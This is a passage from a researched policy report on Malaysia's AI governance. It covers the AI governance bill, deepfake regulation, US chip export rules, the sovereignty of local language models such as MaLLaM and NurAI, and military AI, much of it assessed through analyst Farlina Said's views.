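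Second, one body should set the direction for AI policy. It would take stock of existing policies, set adoption targets and work with regulators that know their sectors. It might also run a national AI project, such as a personalised learning system for crowded classrooms. Third, the authors propose an AI safety institute to test systems in a controlled setting and record harms. It could start small and build on an existing organisation. Fourth, a data governance and ethics centre would help organisations share data while protecting privacy. The paper warns that the Official Secrets Act 1972 may make public bodies reluctant to share.

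The main change from her 2023 comments is in how she assesses existing law. She then named the Penal Code and the two child protection laws as part of the foundation, but the white paper calls them insufficient against deepfakes that threaten people's safety. It also replaces her three leading bodies with a single coordinator. She may have changed her mind or just had more room to explain herself, and some of the new emphasis may be her co-author's.

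A Microsoft employee also commented on the paper, and the company would probably welcome advice to delay binding rules. Other proposals, such as independent assessments and standardised transparency reports, are less convenient for the industry, so the paper does not read like a corporate brief.

### Where the AI bill stands

The bill has repeatedly missed its expected dates. In November 2025 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said drafting was in its final phase (The Star, *AI Governance Bill imminent*, 2025). Rajah & Tann Asia then expected the cabinet to consider the bill in June 2026 (*Regional Round-Up*, 2026). On 10 July NAIO issued a consultation paper, and Access Partnership (2026), a consultancy, described the bill as still in a "pre-drafting phase". In September the minister promised it by the first quarter of 2027 (The Star, *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament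 by Q1 2027*, 2026). By October he expected to table it early in 2027 (The Star, *Gobind*, 2026).

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) summarises NAIO's proposals. A Central AI Authority would oversee safety, investigate incidents and help organisations comply. It could delegate powers to existing regulators with the necessary expertise. The law would cover developers, who shape what a system can do, and deployers, who put it to use. Both would have to give "due regard" to five principles: human dignity, transparency, accountability, safety and data governance. They would also have to report incidents, possibly including near misses. The deputy digital minister told parliament that the bill would create a statutory duty of care, according to The Sun's *Malaysia’s AI bill to introduce statutory duty of care for developers* (2026).

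The law would set three levels of risk. It would ban systems built or used with intent to cause harm. Systems that create a risk of harm without that intent would need risk assessments, documentation and human oversight. Low-risk systems would need to meet only basic requirements.

Much of this resembles the white paper, including the central body, the role for sector regulators and the controlled testing. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, because other countries had already tried most of these ideas. The government launched NAIO the same year the paper appeared, which was probably too soon for the paper to have caused it. The government is also developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

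It is less clear whether the government has followed the paper's advice about haste. In its *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill*, MyDIGITAL asks contractors to review Malaysian laws for gaps, as the paper recommended. But the public had only three weeks to comment on a law for the whole economy, although the paper had called for comprehensive consultation. In her 2026 chapter, Farlina Said lists AI legislation among the developments she expected that year but does not say whether it was premature.

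She also expected a data commission and a digital trust and data strategy in 2026. The National AI Office (NAIO) began consulting on an AI Action Plan for 2026–2030 in July 2025 (*NAIO Invites Public Input For National AI Action Plan*, 2025). Her chapter still called the plan "upcoming" in June 2026, almost six months into the period it was supposed to cover. The status of the plan and the commission remained unclear in late 2026. In October Gobind told parliament about the bill, technical standards and a new body called AI Malaysia, but Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reports nothing from him about the plan or the commission.

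### Rights and binding duties

In the 2023 *Malay Mail* article, Jun-E Tan, a researcher at Khazanah Research Institute in Kuala Lumpur, wanted firmer rules than Farlina Said did. Ayamany quotes Tan proposing "red lines" that might rule out social credit scoring, facial recognition in public places and automated decisions about jobs or public housing. Tan also wanted a register of AI systems, impact assessments and compulsory reporting by companies.

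Tan later attended the white paper workshop, and the paper draws on Tan's work. The paper recommends transparency reports and a rights-based approach, and advises lawmakers to concentrate on high and prohibited risks, but it doesn't specify which uses Malaysia should ban. Tan's approach has the advantage of letting a company or ministry know in advance what it may not do.

The bill instead bans systems according to intent. A city that installs facial recognition to catch thieves does not intend harm, so the ban would probably not apply. Participants at the 2024 workshop noted that intent is also hard to prove.

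The consultation paper's definition of harm may leave further gaps. According to Baker McKenzie, it covers death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a constitutional liberty and breach of any written law. Workshop participants observed that the constitution provides no right to privacy. Courts might read one into other liberties. If they did not, and the data protection law still exempted the government, a state system could invade people's privacy without causing "harm" as the bill defines it. The bill's own exemption is narrower than the data protection law's, since it covers systems used solely for national defence or security. Its scope will depend on how broadly the final text defines security.

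These gaps support the white paper's case for careful preparation, but they do not justify waiting indefinitely. Voluntary guidance creates no duty that a person harmed by an automated decision can enforce. In her 2026 chapter, Farlina Said identifies "limited accountability among AI actors" as an obstacle to Malaysia's ambitions, which suggests she sees the problem too.

Among business critics, Access Partnership warns that sector regulators could impose inconsistent duties on companies that work across several industries. This is a drawback of the sectoral approach that Said and Nabilah favour, and a central authority would have to keep the rules consistent.

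### Skills, research and adoption

A law that requires risk assessments needs people who can carry them out and regulators who can judge them. In her 2026 chapter, Farlina Said finds that Malaysia is short of skills and research. Stanford University's Global Vibrancy Tool, which compares countries' AI activity, ranks Malaysia 26th of 36. The country scores well on responsible AI and internet speed but produces few AI publications, citations and open-source projects.

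According to the science ministry's information centre, research and development spending fell from 1.04 per cent of GDP in 2018 to 0.95 per cent in 2020, then recovered to 1.01 per cent in 2022. The target for 2030 is 3.5 per cent, more than triple the 2022 share. Farlina attributes the low spending partly to the fact that micro, small and medium-sized firms make up 96.1 per cent of businesses and few can afford research. This can't be the whole explanation, because small firms are just as dominant in Germany and South Korea, which spend far more.

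SME Corp, the government agency for smaller firms, found that over 60 per cent of businesses were still at a basic level of digitalisation, although 93.1 per cent had internet access. The white paper quotes a much more optimistic figure from Microsoft and LinkedIn, which put AI adoption in Malaysia at 84 per cent. Both figures can be true if many employees use a chatbot at firms that have changed little else. Her chapter makes the similar point that firms tend to use AI for basic tasks rather than strategic growth.

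She also cites TalentCorp, a government talent agency, which expects AI, digitalisation and the green economy together to have a high impact on 620,000 jobs by 2029, though not necessarily to eliminate them. Software developers and data professionals have been on the country's list of critical shortages in most years since 2015, so it is odd that the chapter's conclusion credits Malaysia with "a robust talent pipeline".

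The Ministry of Digital estimates that AI could add between RM13 billion and RM20 billion a year to the economy by 2030. Malaysia is unlikely to reach the upper end if most firms use AI only for simple tasks.

### Deepfakes and talks with platforms

Farlina Said's recorded views on deepfakes are brief. The white paper calls existing laws insufficient and notes that South Korea updated its sex crime laws to cover deepfakes, while China wrote new rules for companies that provide the technology. It says little about disinformation beyond that deepfakes could weaken trust in information and destabilise democracy. Malaysia's government says its bill would add a "preventive layer" to existing laws, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026).

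In early 2026 she said Malaysia now needed an engagement strategy or "sustained technology diplomacy effort" to get foreign platforms to comply, according to VietnamPlus, which cited Malaysian media. Malaysia was by then enforcing the Online Safety Act and had introduced a "deeming" provision, which treats large platforms as licensed even if they have not applied.

She listed several obstacles, starting with jurisdiction. The victim of a fake sexual image may live in Penang while the company that made the image generator is in California. Platforms also follow their own principles for developing AI and methods of managing safety, so an agreement with one may not suit another. The legal basis for governing image generators is also an obstacle. Finally, she said there was no global consensus on tackling child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Countries widely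 condemn such material, so they probably disagree more about AI-generated images and what platforms must do about them.

The Communications and Multimedia Content Forum of Malaysia, an industry body, called for the government to criminalise AI tools that "undress" people in photographs. Its chief executive said platforms should be legally liable for harm their AI tools enable. A criminal law would help police act against people in Malaysia who sell or use such tools, but it would do less about developers overseas. Farlina's argument for diplomacy is strongest in those cases.

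Indonesia's experience suggests that diplomacy works better with a credible threat behind it. In Nachiappan's volume, Fitriani and Pieter Pandie describe how Indonesia blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 after people used it to make sexual deepfakes. The government restored access only after X, which hosts Grok, committed to safeguards. Malaysia has a much smaller population, so a platform would lose less by leaving. Malaysia therefore has more to gain than Indonesia from making the same demand with other countries.

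## American and Chinese technology, national control and military AI

Malaysia has some leverage over social media platforms because they want Malaysian users. It has much less over the American and Chinese companies that supply its chips, networks and AI models, or over the governments that decide what those companies may sell. Farlina Said has mostly recommended that Malaysia keep dealing with both sides and get better at checking what it buys.

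### Caught between suppliers

In *Navigating cybersecurity amid tech rivalry*, a 2021 article for the website 9DASHLINE, Farlina Said argued that developing countries need foreign technology and training to modernise, and can be "caught in a bind" when rival powers make them choose sides. She advised them to identify their vulnerabilities and strengthen their oversight and technical skills.

Malaysia was already mixing suppliers. The government had awarded its 5G infrastructure project to Sweden's Ericsson, while the country's mobile operators worked with China's Huawei, which also supplied cloud services to Malaysia's main COVID-19 hospital. Farlina Said pointed out that when suppliers follow different standards, someone has to build extra technology to connect their equipment.

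Her best example of weak oversight is a data centre in Papua New Guinea that the Chinese government sponsored. It reportedly had outdated encryption and poor firewall coverage, which could have let outsiders into the system. She blamed this partly on the lack of a well-equipped cybersecurity agency to check the purchase. American equipment needs the same checks. She also reported that Malaysia's technical security agency, CyberSecurity Malaysia, had set up a joint laboratory with Huawei, but she didn't discuss whether this might make the agency less independent when it judges Huawei's products.

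She wrote that Southeast Asian states try to uphold "technological neutrality", the right to choose whichever technology best suits a particular need. This let them stay out of schemes such as the first Trump administration's Clean Network, which aimed to keep Chinese companies out of telecommunications. Neutrality is a reasonable response to pressure not to buy a technology, but it is less useful when the seller's government restricts the sale, as the United States now does with AI chips.

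### American chip controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That month, Farlina Said told the news service BenarNews that the restrictions would probably slow the semiconductor sector, including work linked to data centres. Yusof (2025) repeated the remark in a March article about Malaysia's US$250 million deal to acquire chip designs and technology from the British company Arm. Other analysts in the article said that moving into chip design and manufacturing could make Malaysia less dependent on American AI chips.

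Her prediction was never properly tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. An older restriction stayed in place. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the recipient is in another country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

A stricter rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government cited the risk that buyers there would divert chips to China. Qualifying users headquartered in the United States are exempt.

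A second part of the rule applies worldwide. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to more computing power than that of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The exemption could make Malaysia more dependent on American cloud companies. Microsoft could bring chips to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company buying the same chips for itself would need one. The remote-access rule also threatens business with Chinese customers. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has pledged US$350 million to expand its data centre operations in Malaysia.

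Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with US rules on AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The article puts data centre investment since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion. The government was also asking Washington for clarification and investigating alleged re-exports of chips. It planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

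The rule may also affect Malaysia's older chip industry, because packaging and testing companies will find it harder to show that some advanced chips fall outside the AI controls, depending on where the chip's designer is located. Malaysia accounts for roughly 13 per cent of global assembly, testing and packaging, according to Farlina Said's 2026 chapter in Nachiappan's volume.

### Who controls MaLLaM and NurAI

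In the same chapter, she describes Malaysia's dilemma over whether to adopt existing AI and benefit quickly, or spend money developing its own. Two language models illustrate the choice. Mesolitica, a Malaysian start-up, trained MaLLaM from scratch for Malay. Zetrix, a company that runs Malaysian government digital services, built NurAI on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mainly to answer questions about Islamic law and everyday Muslim life.

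| Layer | MaLLaM | NurAI |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Mesolitica, on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud | DeepSeek |
| Model design | Mistral, a French company | DeepSeek |
| Source material | Mesolitica's selection | DeepSeek's selection, plus Islamic scholarship from Zetrix |
| Finished model | Open for anyone to download | Closed, under Zetrix's control |

Language is the part of MaLLaM that Mesolitica controls most. In *MaLLaM*, Zolkepli, Razak and colleagues (2024) describe building their own tokenizer, which splits text into pieces before a model processes it. On one Malaysian dataset it produced up to 43 per cent fewer pieces than the tokenizers of two foreign models, so processing Malay takes less computing. The training text included Malay Wikipedia, government documents and posts from Malaysian forums. But about 45 per cent of it was computer code from an international collection,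 so the model is less purely Malaysian than the paper suggests.

Mesolitica had no such control over the hardware. It trained the models on 80 Nvidia A100 chips in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with support from an Nvidia programme. Farlina Said also names Amazon's cloud, citing a news report on Mesolitica's December 2024 launch there, but Zolkepli and colleagues describe training only on Azure.

Mesolitica would struggle to train a better version of MaLLaM without Nvidia's and Microsoft's products, though neither company can take back copies that people have already downloaded. It would need a better version to compete, as the largest MaLLaM has 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), which was small even in 2024. MaLLaM's best score on a Malay grammar test was 28.7, slightly above the 27.5 of a model from Singapore. A much stronger successor would need many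 more chips, so Malaysia would depend more on these companies as it tried to build more ambitious models.

Zetrix avoided most of that cost by starting with DeepSeek's model, but NurAI inherited some of that model's political bias. In December 2025 China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, reported asking NurAI three times about human rights in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Each answer gave a version of Beijing's position. When asked about China's human rights reputation, NurAI at first relied entirely on Chinese government narratives, but about two weeks later its answers were much more balanced and drew on American news organisations.

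This is the evidence behind Farlina Said's statement that NurAI gives answers traceable to official Chinese narratives "unless corrected". Correction is difficult because a developer can only fix the problems it finds. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* found that questions in Chinese, or sensitive questions with typing errors, seemed to make NurAI fall back on its original training. It found similar behaviour in a Japanese company's model built on Alibaba's Qwen, so the problem is not limited to Zetrix. The study used only a few prompts per question and the answers varied, so it is hard to say how often an ordinary user would encounter this bias.

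Zetrix did shape NurAI's religious answers. When the researchers asked how to protect the rights of LGBT Malaysians, NurAI advised them to "draw closer to Allah" and change their sexual orientation. Same-sex relationships are a crime in Malaysia, and the researchers thought the answer was intentional. Local control made the model follow Malaysian law and its developer's religious aims, but that does not mean the model serves every Malaysian well.

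Farlina Said calls small open models that developers can customise a possible "third option" for countries like Malaysia. She warns that DeepSeek's model may not be "culturally attuned", which would weaken its value for sovereignty. Open models solve the problem of access, since DeepSeek cannot switch off a copy running on a Malaysian server, but they keep the original developer's built-in assumptions. A Western model would only have different ones. Zolkepli and colleagues trained MaLLaM from scratch partly because adapted English-language models keep traces of English.

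### Several meanings of sovereignty

AI sovereignty is a country's control over the AI it uses, including the hardware, cloud services, models, data and applicable law. Farlina Said writes that "sovereignty" has several meanings in Malaysian policy, often to do with control and jurisdiction. A country can have one kind without the others. For example, Mesolitica controls MaLLaM's data but not the chips.

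She illustrates this with the government's cloud computing guidelines, which favour data residency over strict data localisation. Residency concerns where data is stored, while localisation is a legal requirement to keep it inside the country. Under the guidelines, the treatment of data depends on the level of risk, so a ministry might keep medical records in Malaysia but let a foreign data centre process its public tourism statistics. Strict localisation would keep both in the country, which costs more and shuts out some suppliers.

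Storing data in Malaysia does not put it entirely under Malaysian control, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad. Farlina Said's other example, which concerns jurisdiction more directly, is Malaysia's data protection law. It requires organisations to appoint a data protection officer, so the regulator has a specific person to deal with. She does not rank these forms of control, though a government with limited money would have to decide which it needs most.

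### Can Malaysia keep dealing with both sides?

Malaysia's foreign policy of active non-alignment means engaging all major powers without siding with any of them. Farlina Said describes it as a way to maximise the country's "strategic space". Malaysia also has strong economic reasons for the policy. China is its largest trading partner, and the United States is its third-largest market for semiconductor exports. Amazon, Microsoft and Google plan to invest RM49.1 billion, some of it over a period running to 2038.

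She finds that Malaysia's choice of technology "appears agnostic", with cost and practicality as the main considerations. That is close to the neutrality she described in 2021. The private sector seems to have more freedom to choose than the government. Her chapter mentions local start-ups working with Huawei to use its chips, but the Reuters report she cites is about the Malaysian government saying it was not involved in one such project.

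In the introduction to the same volume, Nachiappan and Dandy Rafitrandi warn that chip controls, limits on computing power and scrutiny of suppliers could force governments and companies into difficult choices. The November 2026 rule supports that warning, because Malaysia can no longer count on using American chips to serve large Chinese customers. It can still run a Huawei phone network alongside a Microsoft data centre because neither depends on the other, but dealing with both sides gets much harder when customers from one need hardware from the other.

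Farlina Said proposes common standards, clearer cybersecurity practices, stronger intellectual property protection and joint bargaining with like-minded countries. Common standards would make it easier to combine or replace suppliers, but they would not secure American export licences. She proposed joint bargaining for negotiations with technology companies, so applying it to the US government stretches her argument.

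It might still help. Four of the five countries newly subject to licensing belong to ASEAN, and they have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule. But they compete for data centres, so each may be tempted to seek a separate deal. Because Washington's stated concern is diversion, their best offer would probably be a reliable way to track chips and check who uses them. This would require the oversight capacity that Farlina Said recommended in 2021. It would also mean helping to enforce an American policy against Chinese buyers, which Beijing might not regard as non-aligned.

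### Her comments on military AI

Farlina Said made her most detailed remarks on military AI in July 2025, in press comments for The Star's *Malaysia moving at own pace*. She said AI could analyse images and other data, detect threats, handle administrative work, suggest more efficient logistics and support training. The armed forces would need people who could operate these systems, and she said such people were hard to train and keep. Asked what equipment Malaysia should buy first, she suggested that the country might be at the stage of acquiring and developing talent.

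She wanted Malaysia to be "prudent" so that its projects could grow "at a measured pace". This is sensible for a country with limited money and skills, which could otherwise buy software that it can't test or maintain. She also noted that the Cyber Security Act treats defence as a critical sector, which extends security duties to its suppliers. She did not say what Malaysia should do if its neighbours moved much faster.

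She doubted that AI would completely change command structures. In July 2026 Malaysian experts discussed a proposal to create a cyber force as a fourth branch of the armed forces, and a Universiti Malaya professor supported it (Universiti Malaya, 2026). That would be a large organisational change, but one driven more by cyber defence than by AI.

She said countries would also have sovereignty concerns about joint operations, and that experts had already noted problems with "the interoperability of algorithms". For example, Malaysian and Australian ships might share a picture of the surrounding sea. If one navy's software labels a boat as a fishing vessel and the other's labels it as a threat, the commanders need to know why, but neither government may want to reveal its training data. Non-alignment encourages Malaysia to buy from many countries, which could make such mismatches more common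 even within its own forces.

Farlina Said's 2016 article on cyber defence was more concerned with law. She hoped that UN experts would clarify when a cyberattack gives a state the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but they failed to agree in 2017. She considered the alleged Chinese theft of files on about 22 million American federal workers to be low in aggression, yet the White House's new deterrence policy included military force among the possible responses to cyberattacks. Without an agreed scale of aggression, governments would struggle to judge what response was proportionate.

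She also thought that participants learned too little from cyber war games if the imaginary enemy had weak strategic aims. She said the games should test officials' knowledge of infrastructure, government operations and law, as well as look for faults in hardware and software. Finally, she recommended that developed countries share technology and knowledge with developing ones. By 2021 she was also treating such transfers as a possible source of dependence.

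### Autonomous weapons

Farlina Said does not appear to have taken a public position on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without human intervention. Her 2026 chapter does not discuss which weapons should be legal. ISIS Malaysia held an event in April 2025, *Military AI governance amid geopolitical rivalry*, and asked which international forums might produce a binding agreement. The programme lists Manoj Harjani of RSIS as the speaker and does not list Farlina.

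Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, proposes a limited treaty in the Lowy Institute's *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI*. It would prohibit systems that select and strike people without further human oversight, and require that a human can veto any lethal action. States would notify one another of tests, set up a hotline for incidents, and suspend the riskiest deployments for at least three to five years. The treaty could take effect once a set number of governments had ratified it, so the most reluctant members could not block it.

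Ngô worries that imported weapons will bring in foreign military doctrine through their software and training manuals. NurAI had a civilian version of this problem. The military version might be harder for a Malaysian commander to notice, because the assumptions built into a weapon about what counts as a threat may only become apparent in combat.

Malaysia's own record is mixed. As ASEAN chair in 2025, it brought military AI into a foreign ministers' statement that expressed concern about autonomous weapons. But it lacks full rights in the UN's expert talks on such weapons, according to RSIS's *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the Killer Robots Debate*. The only Southeast Asian states with full rights are Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore. RSIS also notes that Malaysia has shown interest in loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area before striking), which a future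 agreement might cover.

The uses Farlina Said described are mostly decision support, where software advises a person who then acts. Liu (2024), in *Military AI Governance*, argues that these systems will probably be more widespread than autonomous weapons but have received less attention. Ngô's human veto would not be enough to make decision-support systems safe. If image-analysis software wrongly labels a boat as hostile, an officer with ten seconds to decide may approve the strike because there is no time to check. The slow training and testing that Farlina Said recommends would therefore matter even under a treaty like Ngô's.
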